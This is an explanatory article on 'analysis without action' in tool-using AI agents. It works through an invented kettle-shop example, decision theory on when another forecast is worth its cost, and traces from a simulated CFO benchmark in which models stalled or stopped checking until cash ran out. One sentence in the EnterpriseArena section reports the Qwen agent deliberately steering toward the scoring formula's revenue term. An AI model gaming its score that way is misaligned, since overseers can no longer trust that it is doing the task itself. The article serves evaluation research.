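# Analysis without action: AI agents that keep calling tools and do not decide in time

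## What the failure is and what it is not

Analysis without action is a failure of AI agents, which are large language models that work through a task by calling software tools. The agent keeps gathering information, for instance by running one forecast after another, and takes the action the task requires too late or never. The phrase comes from *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to describe a model that managed a simulated company's money and asked for funds only when the cash had almost run out.

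The failure is easy to miss because each call can look sensible on its own. For example, it is reasonable for a stock manager to count the stock, but the value of another count depends on what the result could still change and how much time is left to act on it.

### How an agent works

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent runs in a loop. The model reasons about the task, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it has finished or needs to ask a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists four components of an agent: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails the model operates under), the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. All four affect behaviour, so a habit of checking too often may not come from the model. For example, a harness that requires a new forecast before every order would also cause it. Researchers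 call the full record of one run, with its reasoning, tool calls and actions, a trace.

In an invented case, an agent manages the stock of a small shop that sells kettles. On Monday morning the shop has 60 kettles in stock. It sells about 10 a day, seven days a week, and the supplier delivers on the fourth morning after an order. The agent has tools to count the stock, read past sales, forecast demand, compare competitors' prices and look up the supplier's terms. It can also place an order, and it ends each day with a command that moves the shop to the next morning.

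On Monday the agent counts the stock, reads the sales records and looks up the delivery time. It works out that the last kettle will sell on Saturday evening, and that an order placed on Wednesday will arrive on Sunday morning, just in time. It ends the day without ordering. On Tuesday it forecasts demand and gets 10 a day. On Wednesday it changes an assumption about the weather, forecasts again and gets the same result. On Thursday it compares prices. It orders on Friday, the kettles arrive on Tuesday, and the shop has no kettles to sell on Sunday or Monday.

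Counting, reading, forecasting and comparing are analysis calls, which return information and leave the shop unchanged. Placing the order is a state-changing action. The last useful moment is the latest time at which an order can still have its intended effect. Here it is Wednesday, because a later order cannot keep the shelf from going empty. An order on Thursday or Friday would still limit the damage, since each further day of delay loses ten more sales.

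Software developers already distinguish tools that only read from tools that change things. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, has a "read-only" label for tools that do not modify their environment. Under the standard, a tool without the label is treated as one that may change things, and software should not trust labels from unknown servers, because a server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents in a simulated smartphone, also sorts its tools into read and write. Its automatic checker judges only the write steps and does not limit how much an agent reads.

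Some tool calls are hard to class as either analysis or action. Analysis can cost money. In the stock-ordering simulation in *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), which is built around an electronics importer, a briefing on the state of a shipping canal costs $30. In the simulated company of Han and colleagues, closing the books gives the agent an accurate view of the finances but uses up its only action that month. They class it as a state-changing action, although it mainly yields information.

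Test environments also differ in how time moves, which affects what a delay looks like in the trace. In Deb and Krishnan's simulation, a week passes only when the agent submits an order, which may be for zero units. Han and colleagues allow up to 20 tool calls a month, and the month ends when the agent raises money, closes the books or passes. Analysis takes no simulated time in either environment, so an agent loses time when it analyses and then lets the period end without taking the action it needed. In *Gaia2*, the clock runs while the model generates text, so a long analysis can use up the time. Real work mostly resembles *Gaia2* in this respect, though a few minutes of forecasting hardly matter when an order takes days to arrive.

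### Three conditions

A run shows analysis without action when three things are true of it:

1. The agent keeps gathering information.
2. An action is warranted on the information it already has.
3. That action comes after the last useful moment, or never.

The second condition is the hard one to establish. Acting was "warranted" if, given what the agent had seen by then, it was a better bet than waiting for another result. That means no result the agent could reasonably expect would have improved the decision enough to justify the cost and delay of getting it (decision theorists call that improvement the value of information). Hindsight does not count, so if a sudden rush empties the shelf on Thursday and nothing in the records pointed to it, the agent was not wrong to wait until Wednesday.

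*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) holds agents to the same standard in a benchmark of single decisions, where the correct action depends only on what the agent has seen so far. When the agent has not yet found an object it needs, the correct actions are those that look in new places, so gathering information can be correct.

In the kettle shop, Tuesday's forecast was productive deliberation, because if it had shown sales of 20 a day, the agent should have ordered at once. Wednesday's forecast was stalling, meaning analysis that could no longer change the decision or was not worth the delay. The shop had 40 kettles left and four days of sales to cover before a delivery could arrive. Only a collapse in demand would have justified waiting, and two days of steady figures showed no sign of one. An agent that stalls for an afternoon but still orders on time wastes calls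 and perhaps some money. Stalling becomes analysis without action when the agent misses the last useful moment to act.

"Stalling" describes behaviour and does not imply a motive, such as fear of committing or a wish to delay. Training that rewarded thoroughness could cause it, and so could a badly written harness or a model that reaches a conclusion but fails to turn it into a tool call. The trace alone seldom shows the cause.

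Evaluators can define related patterns without reference to motive. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defines "repetitive action" as calling the same tool with the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns. This occurred in 28.9% of one model's samples and 12.4% of another's. The paper defines "stagnant reasoning" as an overlap of more than 75% between the text of consecutive reasoning steps. These rules are easy to apply, but they measure repetition, and an agent can stall without repeating itself. The first rule would have missed the kettle agent, which changed an assumption between forecasts, but it would flag an agent that asks three times whether a delivery has arrived while it has nothing else to do.

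### What resembles it

If the agent does its calculations on Monday and then ends each day without making another call, the shelf still empties. This failure is disengagement, in which the agent neither analyses nor acts while the situation changes. Han and colleagues distinguish it from analysis without action, citing GPT-5.4, which passed in 99.1% of its months. A disengaged agent needs to look more often, but the same advice would make a stalling agent worse.

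In another version the agent reads the sales for a week when the shop was half closed, gets 4 a day and concludes that 60 kettles will last 15 days, so it waits. The fault is a wrong diagnosis, which an evaluator cannot detect from the final result (no order, empty shelf). To tell the two failures apart, the evaluator has to find out what the agent understood as well as what it did. Li and colleagues asked factual questions and a next-action question about each of 19,663 situations, and had each question answered independently. Most of the systems they tested choose from a supplied list in a single pass, without writing out reasoning. They included one reasoning model, GPT-6.1, for comparison, and 85% of its wrong actions came in situations where it had answered every factual question correctly.

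Given that figure, we can't safely assume that a bad action comes from a misreading. The figure does not measure stalling, because each item is a single choice with no deadline. Li and colleagues also warn that their questions may leave out a fact needed for the decision. If so, a wrong action after correct answers would not show that the agent decided badly.

An agent may also spend all of Wednesday reasoning at length about what demand might be, and never open the sales records. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied this in 4,018 runs of agents on software problems. By overthinking they mean relying on internal reasoning where the agent should have sought feedback from its environment, and they call one form of it "analysis paralysis". The name invites confusion. Their agents had too little contact with the outside world, while the kettle agent had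 plenty and did not use it. (Their "premature disengagement", too, is something else: an agent ends the task because its own reasoning predicts the outcome, without checking.)

Two failures that can be mistaken for this one involve acting. The first is premature commitment. On Monday morning the agent orders 100 kettles without checking the delivery schedule, which would have shown that 100 were already on their way. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests whether an agent established the relevant evidence before a consequential call, and whether that evidence concerned the right item in the right state. It is not enough for the agent to have checked something earlier in the run.

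Steady behaviour is also not a sign that an agent has looked enough. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a model ten times on each of 100 questions and compared its internal states at the fourth step across the runs. Where those states were similar, the runs tended to vary less in length. But the states were about as similar on questions the model kept getting wrong as on those it got right.

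The second is over-response, in which the agent diagnoses the shortage correctly and orders in time, but pays for 400 kettles by express courier. In a real example from Deb and Krishnan, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by using air freight, locking in shipping rates for four weeks and ordering 80 more units, when demand was about 20 a week and 117 units were already in transit. A test that counted only empty shelves would have scored this as a success.

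Justified waiting is not a failure, but it is the behavior an evaluator is most likely to mistake for stalling. Suppose a hotel will confirm on Tuesday whether it wants 200 kettles. An agent that holds its order until then loses nothing, because an order placed on Wednesday still arrives in time, and the hotel's answer could change the order quantity several times over. Deb and Krishnan built the same situation into their simulation. A false alarm at the canal and a real closure look identical for one week, and the agent can tell them apart the week after. Whether it should wait that week still depends on how much stock is left.

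Sometimes the right course is not to act, so a measure of stalling should not penalise every run that ends without action. *AgentAbstain* (Liu et al., 2026) tested 17 models on paired tasks that measure acting and holding back together, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a paired accuracy of 59.5%. *From Evidence to Action* also gives credit to an agent that investigates and then, on good evidence, does nothing.

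### Ignored analysis and misleading analysis

The kettle agent can run forecast after forecast, place no order and run out of stock for two different reasons, and the traces can look nearly the same. In the first case, its analysis shows that it must act, but it doesn't. On Monday it writes that it must order by Wednesday, and on Wednesday it runs another forecast. This is a knowing-doing gap, a difference between what an agent correctly states or computes and what it then does. In the second case, the analysis wrongly shows no need to act, and the agent follows it. The forecasting tool assumes sales of 4 a day, so every new forecast shows two weeks of stock and the agent waits. Better forecasts would help only in the second case.

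The run that gave the failure its name is mostly an example of the second case. The agent, built on Qwen3.5-397B, began with a cash forecast that assumed a 6% lending rate and showed little risk. It ran dozens more forecasts over the following months and kept to its plan because they continued to show healthy cash. In month 31 it ran four in a row and still did not ask for money. It asked in month 33, with $261,000 left, although funds take one to six months to arrive. The name "analysis without action" is slightly unfair here, since for most of the run the agent did what its analysis supported.

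The agent was only partly misled, however. The forecasting tool works from assumptions that the agent supplies, and the agent never opened the company's financial records to check them. The loan portfolio was shrinking while the forecasts stayed optimistic, and cash had been falling for months before the request. The evidence the agent already had justified raising money well before month 33, regardless of the forecasts. So the run meets the second condition, though less directly than the name suggests.

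GPT-5.4 showed both cases within a single month. It correctly concluded from the cash-flow statement that survival depended on slowing growth or raising capital soon. It then ran a forecast with default assumptions, which showed cash doubling over the year, and abandoned its earlier conclusion.

A workable way to sort such runs is to check what the agent's own analysis supported at the last moment when acting would still have helped. If it supported acting, the agent ignored it. If it supported waiting, and nothing else the agent had seen contradicted it, the agent waited reasonably, relying on a bad tool, and the run is not a case of analysis without action.

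Researchers have looked for the failure in traces of long runs, in simulations that compare an agent with a fixed decision rule on the same task (a reference policy), in small decisions where the right action is known, and in records of agents writing software. Others use probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Using probes, Cheng, Fan and colleagues found in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) that in most errors the model correctly represented internally whether it needed a tool, but then did the opposite. These errors include calling tools it did not need.

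## When another forecast is worth its cost

It is often possible to calculate whether another forecast is worth its cost. Statisticians and decision theorists have studied this question since the 1940s, and their methods apply to an agent calling a forecasting tool much as they apply to a company commissioning a market study.

### The value of information

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out information value theory in a 1966 paper, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). He measured information by how much it increases the monetary value of a decision. Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone, and Howard objected that this ignores how much an event matters to the person deciding.

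The value of information is the expected cost of the best action the agent can choose now, minus the expected cost if it sees the result first and then chooses. Let C(a) be the cost that follows from action a, let r be the result of the forecast, and let E stand for an expected value. Then:

V = minₐ E[C(a)] − Eᵣ( minₐ E[C(a) | r] )

In the first term the agent picks the cheapest action before it knows r, and in the second it picks the cheapest action for each r. If the same action is cheapest for every r, the two terms are equal and V is zero. Under the basic stopping rule, the agent makes another call only if V is greater than the price of the call plus the cost of the delay.

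Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1, and its competitors' lowest bid could be anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance would add only 1/96 to that, while learning the competitors' lowest bid would add 27/96, doubling the expected profit. The company is only twice as uncertain about the competing bid as about its own cost, but it can use knowledge of that bid to control whether it wins. The size of an uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to whether it is worth investigating.

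Howard called perfect knowledge of an uncertain quantity "clairvoyance". No forecast of that quantity can be worth more than clairvoyance, so an agent can first rule out any forecasting call that would not be worth making even if the forecast were perfect.

A forecast's value is an average over possible outcomes, so a single result can disappoint. In a follow-up paper in 1967, Howard calculated that perfect knowledge of the lowest competing bid is worthless one time in four. One time in sixteen, it leaves the company worse off because it wins a contract that loses money. This is another reason not to judge an agent's forecasts by hindsight.

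James Matheson extended the theory to analysis and computation in 1968. He observed that people usually decide how much analysis to do by intuition and budget. In the same bidding problem, he considered a fuller study that would narrow the estimate of the company's cost but leave some uncertainty. The study was worth about 0.0035, a third of the value of knowing the cost exactly.

### A worked example

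Suppose the kettle shop has a 30% chance of a shortage that would cost it $60. A $10 backup delivery would prevent the shortage. The agent has a forecasting tool that is right 80% of the time, whether or not a shortage is coming.

Without a forecast, doing nothing has an expected cost of $18 (30% of $60) and the backup costs $10, so the agent should buy the backup. It should do so whenever the chance of a shortage is above one in six, because the expected loss is then more than $10.

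The value of one forecast can be calculated over 100 weeks like this one, of which 30 would bring a shortage. The forecast correctly predicts a shortage in 24 of those 30 weeks and wrongly predicts one in 14 of the other 70. The agent buys the backup in these 38 weeks, which costs $380. It does nothing in the remaining 62 weeks, but 6 of them bring a shortage, at a total cost of $360. The two costs add up to $740, or $7.40 a week. Acting at once costs $10 a week, so the forecast is worth $2.60. A perfect forecast would be worth $7, since the agent would pay $10 in only 30 of the 100 weeks, an average of $3 a week.

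Should the agent run a second forecast if it would be as accurate as the first and their errors would be independent?

After a positive forecast, the chance of a shortage is 24 in 38, or 63%. If a second forecast is also positive, the chance rises further and the agent buys the backup. If it is negative, the two results cancel and the chance goes back to 30%, which is still high enough for the agent to buy the backup. The second forecast can't change the decision, so by itself it is worth nothing.

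After a negative forecast, the chance of a shortage is 6 in 62, or about 10%, and the agent would do nothing. A second forecast has a 26% chance of being positive. A positive result would bring the chance of a shortage back to 30%, where buying the backup saves $8 compared with doing nothing, so the second forecast is worth 26% of $8, or about $2.10.

These figures assume that the second forecast adds new information. A deterministic tool always returns the same output for the same inputs, so repeating the call is worth nothing. In many real cases, the second forecast is only partly new because both draw on the same sales records. If half the time the second forecast merely copied the first, its value after a negative result would fall from $2.10 to about $1. An agent that treats each rerun as entirely new evidence will overestimate its value.

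Finally, suppose a customer's order is on hold while the agent decides, which costs the shop $3 per forecast. The first forecast is worth only $2.60, so the agent should buy the backup at once.

### When to stop a series of forecasts

Valuing forecasts one at a time can lead an agent to stop too soon. After a positive forecast, one more is worth nothing, but two more are worth about $1.10 together, because two negatives would lower the chance of a shortage to 10% and let the agent skip a backup it probably wouldn't need. To handle such cases, the agent has to value a whole plan for when to get another forecast and when to stop.

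During the Second World War, a complaint from the US Navy led Abraham Wald to develop the theory of when to stop gathering evidence. According to Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the Navy compared two projectile designs by firing a number of rounds fixed in advance. A captain objected that an experienced officer would often see which design was better long before the last round. The economist Milton Friedman and his colleague W. Allen Wallis could not solve the problem and took it to Wald.

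In Wald's approach, the experimenter chooses after every observation whether to accept one hypothesis, accept the other, or observe again. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, judged a rule by its risk, which is the expected loss from a wrong final decision plus the expected cost of the observations. Applied to the shortage, the lowest expected cost J when the chance of a shortage is p satisfies:

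J(p) = min{ 10, 60p, c + E[J(p′)] }

The three terms are the costs of buying the backup, doing nothing, and running another forecast. The full cost of a forecast, including delay, is c, and p′ is the chance of a shortage after seeing the forecast. The solution has two thresholds for the chance of a shortage. The agent buys the backup above the upper threshold, does nothing below the lower one, and runs another forecast in between. As c rises, the thresholds move closer together until they meet and the agent no longer runs another forecast.

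| Full cost of each forecast | Best rule | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | Buy the backup once positives lead negatives by two; do nothing once negatives lead by two | $7.24 |
| $2 | Buy the backup once positives lead by one; do nothing once negatives lead by two | $9.24 |
| $3 | Buy the backup at once | $10.00 |

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test for choosing between two simple hypotheses needs fewer observations on average than Wald's sequential test with the same error rates.

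In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the idea to a machine's own reasoning. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing, usually in time. The full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) assumes the agent continues in the best way after the computation, and includes the gains and costs of those further steps. This solves the problem with pairs of forecasts. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the rule that an agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (1999), which summarizes part of Russell and Wefald's book, lists two cases in which computing is pointless, and they match the two conditions that define stalling: the delay outweighs the gain, or the result can't make a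 difference.

*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies this comparison of benefit and cost to how agents that operate software through its screens reason, use tools, gather evidence and check results. It points out that these activities can have effects outside the agent. A single tool call may both return information and change something, so the agent has to count side effects too.

Working out the best plan is often impractical. One shortcut is the one-step rule, under which an agent values each look as if it were the last one possible. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that if this rule favours another look, the best plan does too. But the rule tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one result.

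This gives an evaluator two tests. A call was justified if its one-step value exceeded its cost, and unjustified if even perfect information would have been worth less than the call cost. After a positive forecast in the shop, for example, perfect information is worth about $3.70, so paying $4 for another forecast would be a mistake under any plan. If neither test settles the question, the evaluator has to work out the plan.

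Hay and colleagues also showed that the average number of looks under the best plan is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a look. In the shop, with forecasts at $1, that limit is seven, and the best plan uses about three on average. A single run can take much longer if the results keep cancelling out. Even under the best plan, about one run in thirty would still be undecided after six forecasts. A long series of calls is therefore a reason to examine a trace, but it is weak evidence of stalling until the evaluator knows what the results were.

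### Delay and the last useful moment

A forecast may take a software agent very little compute, in which case the main drawback is the delay. Delay often does no harm at first and then suddenly does a lot, because an action takes time to work and may be started too late.

The agent finds the last useful moment to act by estimating when the harm would begin and subtracting the longest time the action might take to work. In Han and colleagues' simulated company, where funds take one to six months to arrive, an agent that needs the money by month 20 has to ask for it by month 14. If the estimate of month 20 could be two months too late, the agent should count back from month 18 and ask by month 12.

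Month 14 is the last month in which the agent can make a request and be sure of success, but a later request may still work. If all six waiting times are equally likely, a request in month 15 has a five in six chance of succeeding, and a request in month 19 has a one in six chance. An agent that has missed month 14 should usually still ask as soon as it can. An evaluator should state whether its deadline is the last safe date or the last date with any chance of success, since the two can be months apart.

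The shop example can include the same lead time. The backup delivery now takes one to six weeks, with each number of weeks equally likely. The possible shortage is six weeks away, and a forecast takes a week to produce. If the agent waits for the forecast, one in six of its backup deliveries will arrive too late. Over 100 such cases, the forecast correctly predicts 24 shortages, but in 4 of them the delivery is late and the shop loses $60 each time. These losses average $2.40 per case and reduce the value of the forecast from $2.60 to 20 cents. If the agent had run the forecast a week earlier, the delay would have cost nothing. A forecast priced between 20 cents and $2.60 would therefore have been productive deliberation a week earlier, but is stalling now.

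Wald noted that in agricultural experiments, making one observation at a time could take so long that the result would be almost worthless, and he allowed for several observations in a single stage. Similarly, when delay would do more harm than extra calls, an agent should run the checks it needs in parallel, even if some turn out to be unnecessary.

### Waiting for news

Sometimes the agent can learn more by waiting than by analysing. Suppose the supplier will tell the shop on Thursday, for free, whether its delivery is coming. If the agent can still buy the backup for $10 on Thursday and have it arrive in time, it should wait. It will then need the backup only 30% of the time, so it will pay $3 on average. Waiting saves $7 compared with buying the backup now, which is the most any information could be worth here.

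Waiting can be right even when it carries a risk. It still beats acting now if the backup will cost $30 on Thursday (the break-even price is about $33), or if by then its chance of arriving in time is only two in three (the break-even chance is about 61%). An agent may be right to let the last safe date pass when decisive news is close. A missed deadline does not prove that the agent stalled, so an evaluator also needs to consider what it stood to learn by waiting, and when.

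Waiting has value because some actions are hard to undo. Economists call this option value, since an agent that waits keeps the option of not paying. If the shop could cancel the backup on Thursday for a full refund, ordering now and cancelling on good news would also cost $3 on average. The agent would gain nothing by waiting, and ordering early would avoid the risk of missing the deadline. When an action is easy to reverse, it is usually better to act first and check afterwards.

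A trace can show whether an agent is waiting in this way or stalling, at least in clear cases. The agent that waits for the supplier can say what news it expects, when the news will arrive and which answer would change its decision. An agent that reruns a forecast on unchanged data has no date by which it expects to learn something new.

### When the agent does not know the odds

The most obvious objection is that the agent doesn't know the true probabilities. For example, nobody gives a shop's stock manager a probability of exactly 30%.

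A rough estimate of the chance of a shortage is often enough to decide whether to run a forecast. In the shop example, a single $1 forecast is worth running if that chance is between about 7% and 39%, so an agent that guesses 20% when the truth is 35% will still make the right choice about the first forecast. The range is wider if the agent can run several forecasts. After one positive result, the chance of a shortage is 63%, and the best plan is still to run another forecast at $1.

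Misjudging the tool's accuracy can do more damage. The agent's forecast is right 80% of the time. If it were right 60% of the time, a negative result would lower the chance of a shortage from 30% to only 22%. The agent would still buy the backup, so the forecast would be worth nothing. In this example, the forecast has value only if it is right more than 68% of the time. An agent that trusts a poor tool will keep paying for results that should not affect its decision.

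The calculation also gives no value to checking a possibility the agent has not considered, such as the supplier going bankrupt. One commenter on the LessWrong post *value of information four examples* argues that the method assumes a complete and unbiased model, and that for open-ended problems such as choosing a career it is mostly useful for deciding when to stop gathering information. This narrows the method's use, but deciding when to stop matters most for an agent that keeps calling tools. Giving the agent explicit probabilities may also help. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) found in *Calibrate-Then-Act* that agents given them were better at weighing further exploration against committing.

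A second objection is that estimating the value of information also takes effort. If the agent must first calculate whether a forecast is worthwhile, it should arguably calculate whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on without end. An agent could stall on these calculations as easily as on the forecasts themselves.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* judges an agent by whether its program is the best one its hardware could run for the tasks it faces, not by whether it deliberates the right amount in each decision. The paper compares this to judging general rules instead of single acts in ethics. A designer can do the lengthy calculation once, in advance, and give the agent a simple rule for when to stop deliberating. The agent will sometimes stop too early or too late, but it is still well designed if no rule its hardware could run does better overall.

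Herbert Simon had already proposed a less demanding standard in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He argued that an account of rational choice should include the chooser's limits, and that choosers may deliberately simplify a situation to fit their computing capacity. They look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one, a practice Simon called satisficing. To do this, they set an aspiration level, which Simon, as quoted by Competition Policy International, defined as the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics gives the example of a household that saves 10% of its income every month, a rule of thumb that spares it the work of collecting information.

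In the shop, an agent does fairly well by always running one forecast and following it. When a forecast costs $1, this rule has an expected cost of $8.40, compared with $7.24 for the best plan and $10 for acting at once. When a forecast costs $2, the rule is nearly as good as the best plan, at $9.40 compared with $9.24. The rule fails at $3, where the agent should not forecast at all, so whoever writes it still needs a rough idea of what delay costs.

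The aspiration level also has to fit the decision. An agent told to buy the backup only when it is 95% sure of a shortage would keep forecasting until positive forecasts outnumbered negative ones by three. But if the backup costs $10 and a shortage without it would cost $60, the agent should be willing to buy when the chance of a shortage is 17%.

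## Traces from a simulated finance chief

The term "analysis without action" comes from a run in EnterpriseArena, a simulated lending company that Han and colleagues built to test whether language models can manage a company's money over many years. The agent acts as chief financial officer and has to keep the company from running out of cash for 132 months (eleven years).

### The rules of EnterpriseArena

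The company starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers with an average loan of $10,000, and no debt. It pays out each loan at once and gets the money back slowly, so rapid growth drains its cash even when the business is healthy. Interest rates, share prices and other economic conditions follow real monthly data from 2015 to 2025 and are the same in every run. The company's margins, customer growth and repayments vary at random, so two agents can make identical choices and get different results.

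The agent can use its 20 analysis calls a month to check the cash balance, look up market data, open the company's financial documents, or run a cash-flow forecast. It then ends the month by closing the books, requesting funding, or passing.

The agent can request equity (money from selling new shares) or debt. Whether a request succeeds depends partly on chance. The odds for equity depend on how volatile the stock market is, and they fall by a quarter after each successful round. The odds for debt depend on interest rates and on how much the company already owes. The odds for debt begin to fall once debt is more than half of equity, and they reach zero when debt is about 1.17 times equity. A successful request brings in 70% to 100% of the amount after one to six months, with each delay equally likely. The agent learns the outcome only when the delay ends.

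If cash turns negative, the run ends with a score of zero. An agent that reaches the end scores:

Score = 5 × revenue over the last twelve months + remaining cash − $5,000 × number of analysis calls

Even an agent that used every call in every month would lose only $13.2 million to the penalty. The formula also subtracts nothing for shares sold or for debt still owed, so an agent that sells shares and keeps the money gains a dollar of score for every dollar raised. A real finance chief would worry about diluting shareholders, but in EnterpriseArena the main reason not to sell shares is that each successful equity round lowers the odds of the next. An agent gains very little by delaying its first request.

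The harness wipes the conversation at the end of every month, so the agent can carry information forward only by writing notes. It sees its five latest notes automatically and can search the others. An agent that repeats an analysis may therefore be recovering something it failed to write down.

### One hundred calls before the first request

The agent in the named run used Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba. It made 100 analysis calls before it asked for money:

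| Months | Cash checks | Market checks | Forecasts | Monthly loan growth in the agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Not stated |
| 1–17 | 7 | 20 | 25 | Mostly 0.89% or 2% |
| 18–24 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 3% |
| 25–33 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 0% from month 31 |
| Total | 9 | 46 | 45 | |

Besides leaving the financial documents unopened, it never closed the books.

In month 0 the agent correctly noted that a new loan uses cash immediately, while the interest arrives a month later. It looked up two market interest rates and ran its first forecast, and it mostly repeated these two steps for the next 17 months. In month 3, for instance, it ran three forecasts comparing loan growth of 0.89%, 2% and 3% a month.

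In month 18 the agent settled on 3% growth. The company's outstanding loans then fell from $29.3 million to $28.3 million and later to $27.5 million, whereas growth of 3% a month would have brought them to about $31 million. The agent kept running forecasts that supported its plan and never checked the cash balance between months 18 and 24. By month 22 it was explicitly trying to raise its score through the revenue term in the formula.

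Cash then fell month after month. The agent ran three forecasts in month 30 and cut its planned growth to zero in month 31, but did not ask for funds until month 33.

With $261,000 left, the funding request had little chance of helping, and the company ran out of cash. Across this model's five runs, 60% of funding requests succeeded, and only one in six successful requests pays out after one month. If the company had one month left, the chance of getting the money in time was therefore about one in ten.

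With the longest delay, the agent had to ask for money by month 27 to receive it by month 33. To leave time to learn that the first request had failed and make a second, it had to ask by month 21. Cash may still be rising then. In GPT-5.4's run, it peaked in month 24. An agent that waits for its bank balance to fall before asking can easily be too late.

The agent made about 2.9 tool calls a month over the last nine months, up from 2.6 in the seven months before but below the 3.1 of months 1 to 17. Han and colleagues describe this as an increase in tool use, but their counts show a smaller change than that suggests. The agent used about 15% of the calls available to it. The trace shows that it kept to a steady routine of checking even when conditions got worse.

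### Self-confirming forecasts

The 45 forecasts did little to change the agent's mind because the agent supplied their assumptions. If it enters 3% growth, the forecast shows a company growing at 3%, whether or not the real company is growing. The forecasts were self-confirming because their results followed from the plan they were supposed to test.

In month 3 the agent tested the plan with three forecasts that varied the growth rate, an important input. All the rates were positive, so none of the forecasts covered a shrinking loan book, which is what the company later had. Comparing forecasts has no value if every result leads to the same action, and the agent passed in all of these months.

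The agent may not have been able to choose the growth rate. None of the three monthly actions sets it, and GPT-5.4 wrote late in its own run that it had no direct way to control growth. If the same was true for Qwen3.5-397B, many of its forecasts compared options it did not have.

The 6% lending rate in the agent's first forecast was also doubtful, but correcting it might not have helped. GPT-5.4 found in month 0 that market rates did not match the tool's 6% default. In month 5 it reran the forecast at 1.95%, and the result still showed no months of negative cash flow.

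The early forecasts correctly predicted that cash would rise. GPT-5.4's first forecast showed the balance rising from $15 million to $30.6 million over a year, and in its run the balance reached $40.3 million by month 24. A lender builds up cash when its borrowers repay old loans faster than it makes new ones, but it then has fewer loans left to bring in interest and repayments. The balance rose partly because the business was shrinking, even though the rise looked reassuring.

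To discover this, the agent needed information that did not depend on its own assumptions, which another forecast at 3% growth could not provide. It could have closed the books in month 21 and compared the actual loans with what it had expected two months earlier. The two differed by about $3.6 million.

For the first two years, the agent's analysis supported carrying on as it was, so an instruction to act on that analysis would not have changed its course. The instruction could have helped only in the last nine months, when the agent could see cash falling.

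### GPT-5.4 stops looking

GPT-5.4 had a similar outcome with very little analysis. It began well, making nine tool calls in month 0, five of them to the company's documents. The documents showed that the business had generated only $170,000 of operating cash in a year, while loan growth had used up $52.1 million. The agent dropped this warning after its first forecast.

In months 1 to 27, the agent made 11 tool calls and passed every time. It made no calls in more than half of those months. It also began to rely on old figures. In month 27 it cited a cash balance of $37.4 million, when the company had $34.4 million.

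The company nearly failed in month 34, when cash fell to $1.9 million. It recovered to about $15 million by month 52. Han and colleagues describe the agent as taking no consequential action during the run, so the recovery was apparently luck. In month 54 the agent decided that it had enough cash not to need further checks. Four months later it called a balance of $6.3 million healthy, when the company actually had about $550,000. Cash turned negative in month 59.

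The monthly reset may have contributed, because an old balance in a note can look current. But checking the cash balance would have lowered the score by only $5,000, and this agent had far more reason to check again than Qwen3.5-397B had to run a forty-fifth forecast. A check in month 58 would have revealed the problem, but a successful request was certain to pay out in time only if the agent made it by month 53.

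GPT-5.4 repeatedly gave avoiding debt and dilution as its reason for not acting. That would be reasonable in a real company, but the scoring rule available to the agent rewarded revenue and cash, and selling shares early would have scored better.

### What the human experts did differently

Two finance professionals, one with more than eight years of experience and the other with more than fourteen, managed the company with the same tools and actions as the models, and both kept it going to the end. The table compares them with four of the eleven models in the March 2026 tests. The percentages are shares of all monthly actions.

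| | Survived | Average months | Analysis calls a month | Closed the books | Requested funding | Average raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% | 131 | 0.2 | 94.3% | 3.4% | $207.1M |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | 2.2 | 28.1% | 13.5% | $92.4M |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | 3.9 | 0.0% | 5.2% | $25.9M |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | 0.8 | 0.6% | 0.3% | $1.7M |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 38 | 4.6 | 6.9% | 0.0% | $0 |

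The experts made only about 26 analysis calls each in eleven years, but this is weak evidence that they succeeded by analysing less, because they also closed the books about 124 times. Counting those closings, they gathered information slightly more than once a month. That is still less often than Qwen3.5-397B did, but the experts were looking at the company's actual accounts instead of a forecast built on guesses.

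Closing the books also had almost no downside. The agent must end every month with an action, and closing carries no tool penalty. If the agent does not want to request funding that month, its only alternative to closing is to pass and learn nothing. Qwen3.5-397B still passed in 94.8% of its months.

The experts asked for money only four or five times each, and 75% of their requests succeeded. They built up cash in the first 20 months, and their lowest balance averaged $14.3 million, barely below the amount they started with. They raised money long before any emergency, so they didn't need to work out how late a request could still help.

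The published means and standard deviations imply that the two experts took quite different approaches. One raised about $110 million, all from equity, while the other raised about $304 million, half of it debt. Both approaches worked, though two people are too few to show what experts generally do. EnterpriseArena's scoring also helped them, because it heavily rewarded raising money and keeping it. Remaining cash made up about 90% of their average score of $152.2 million.

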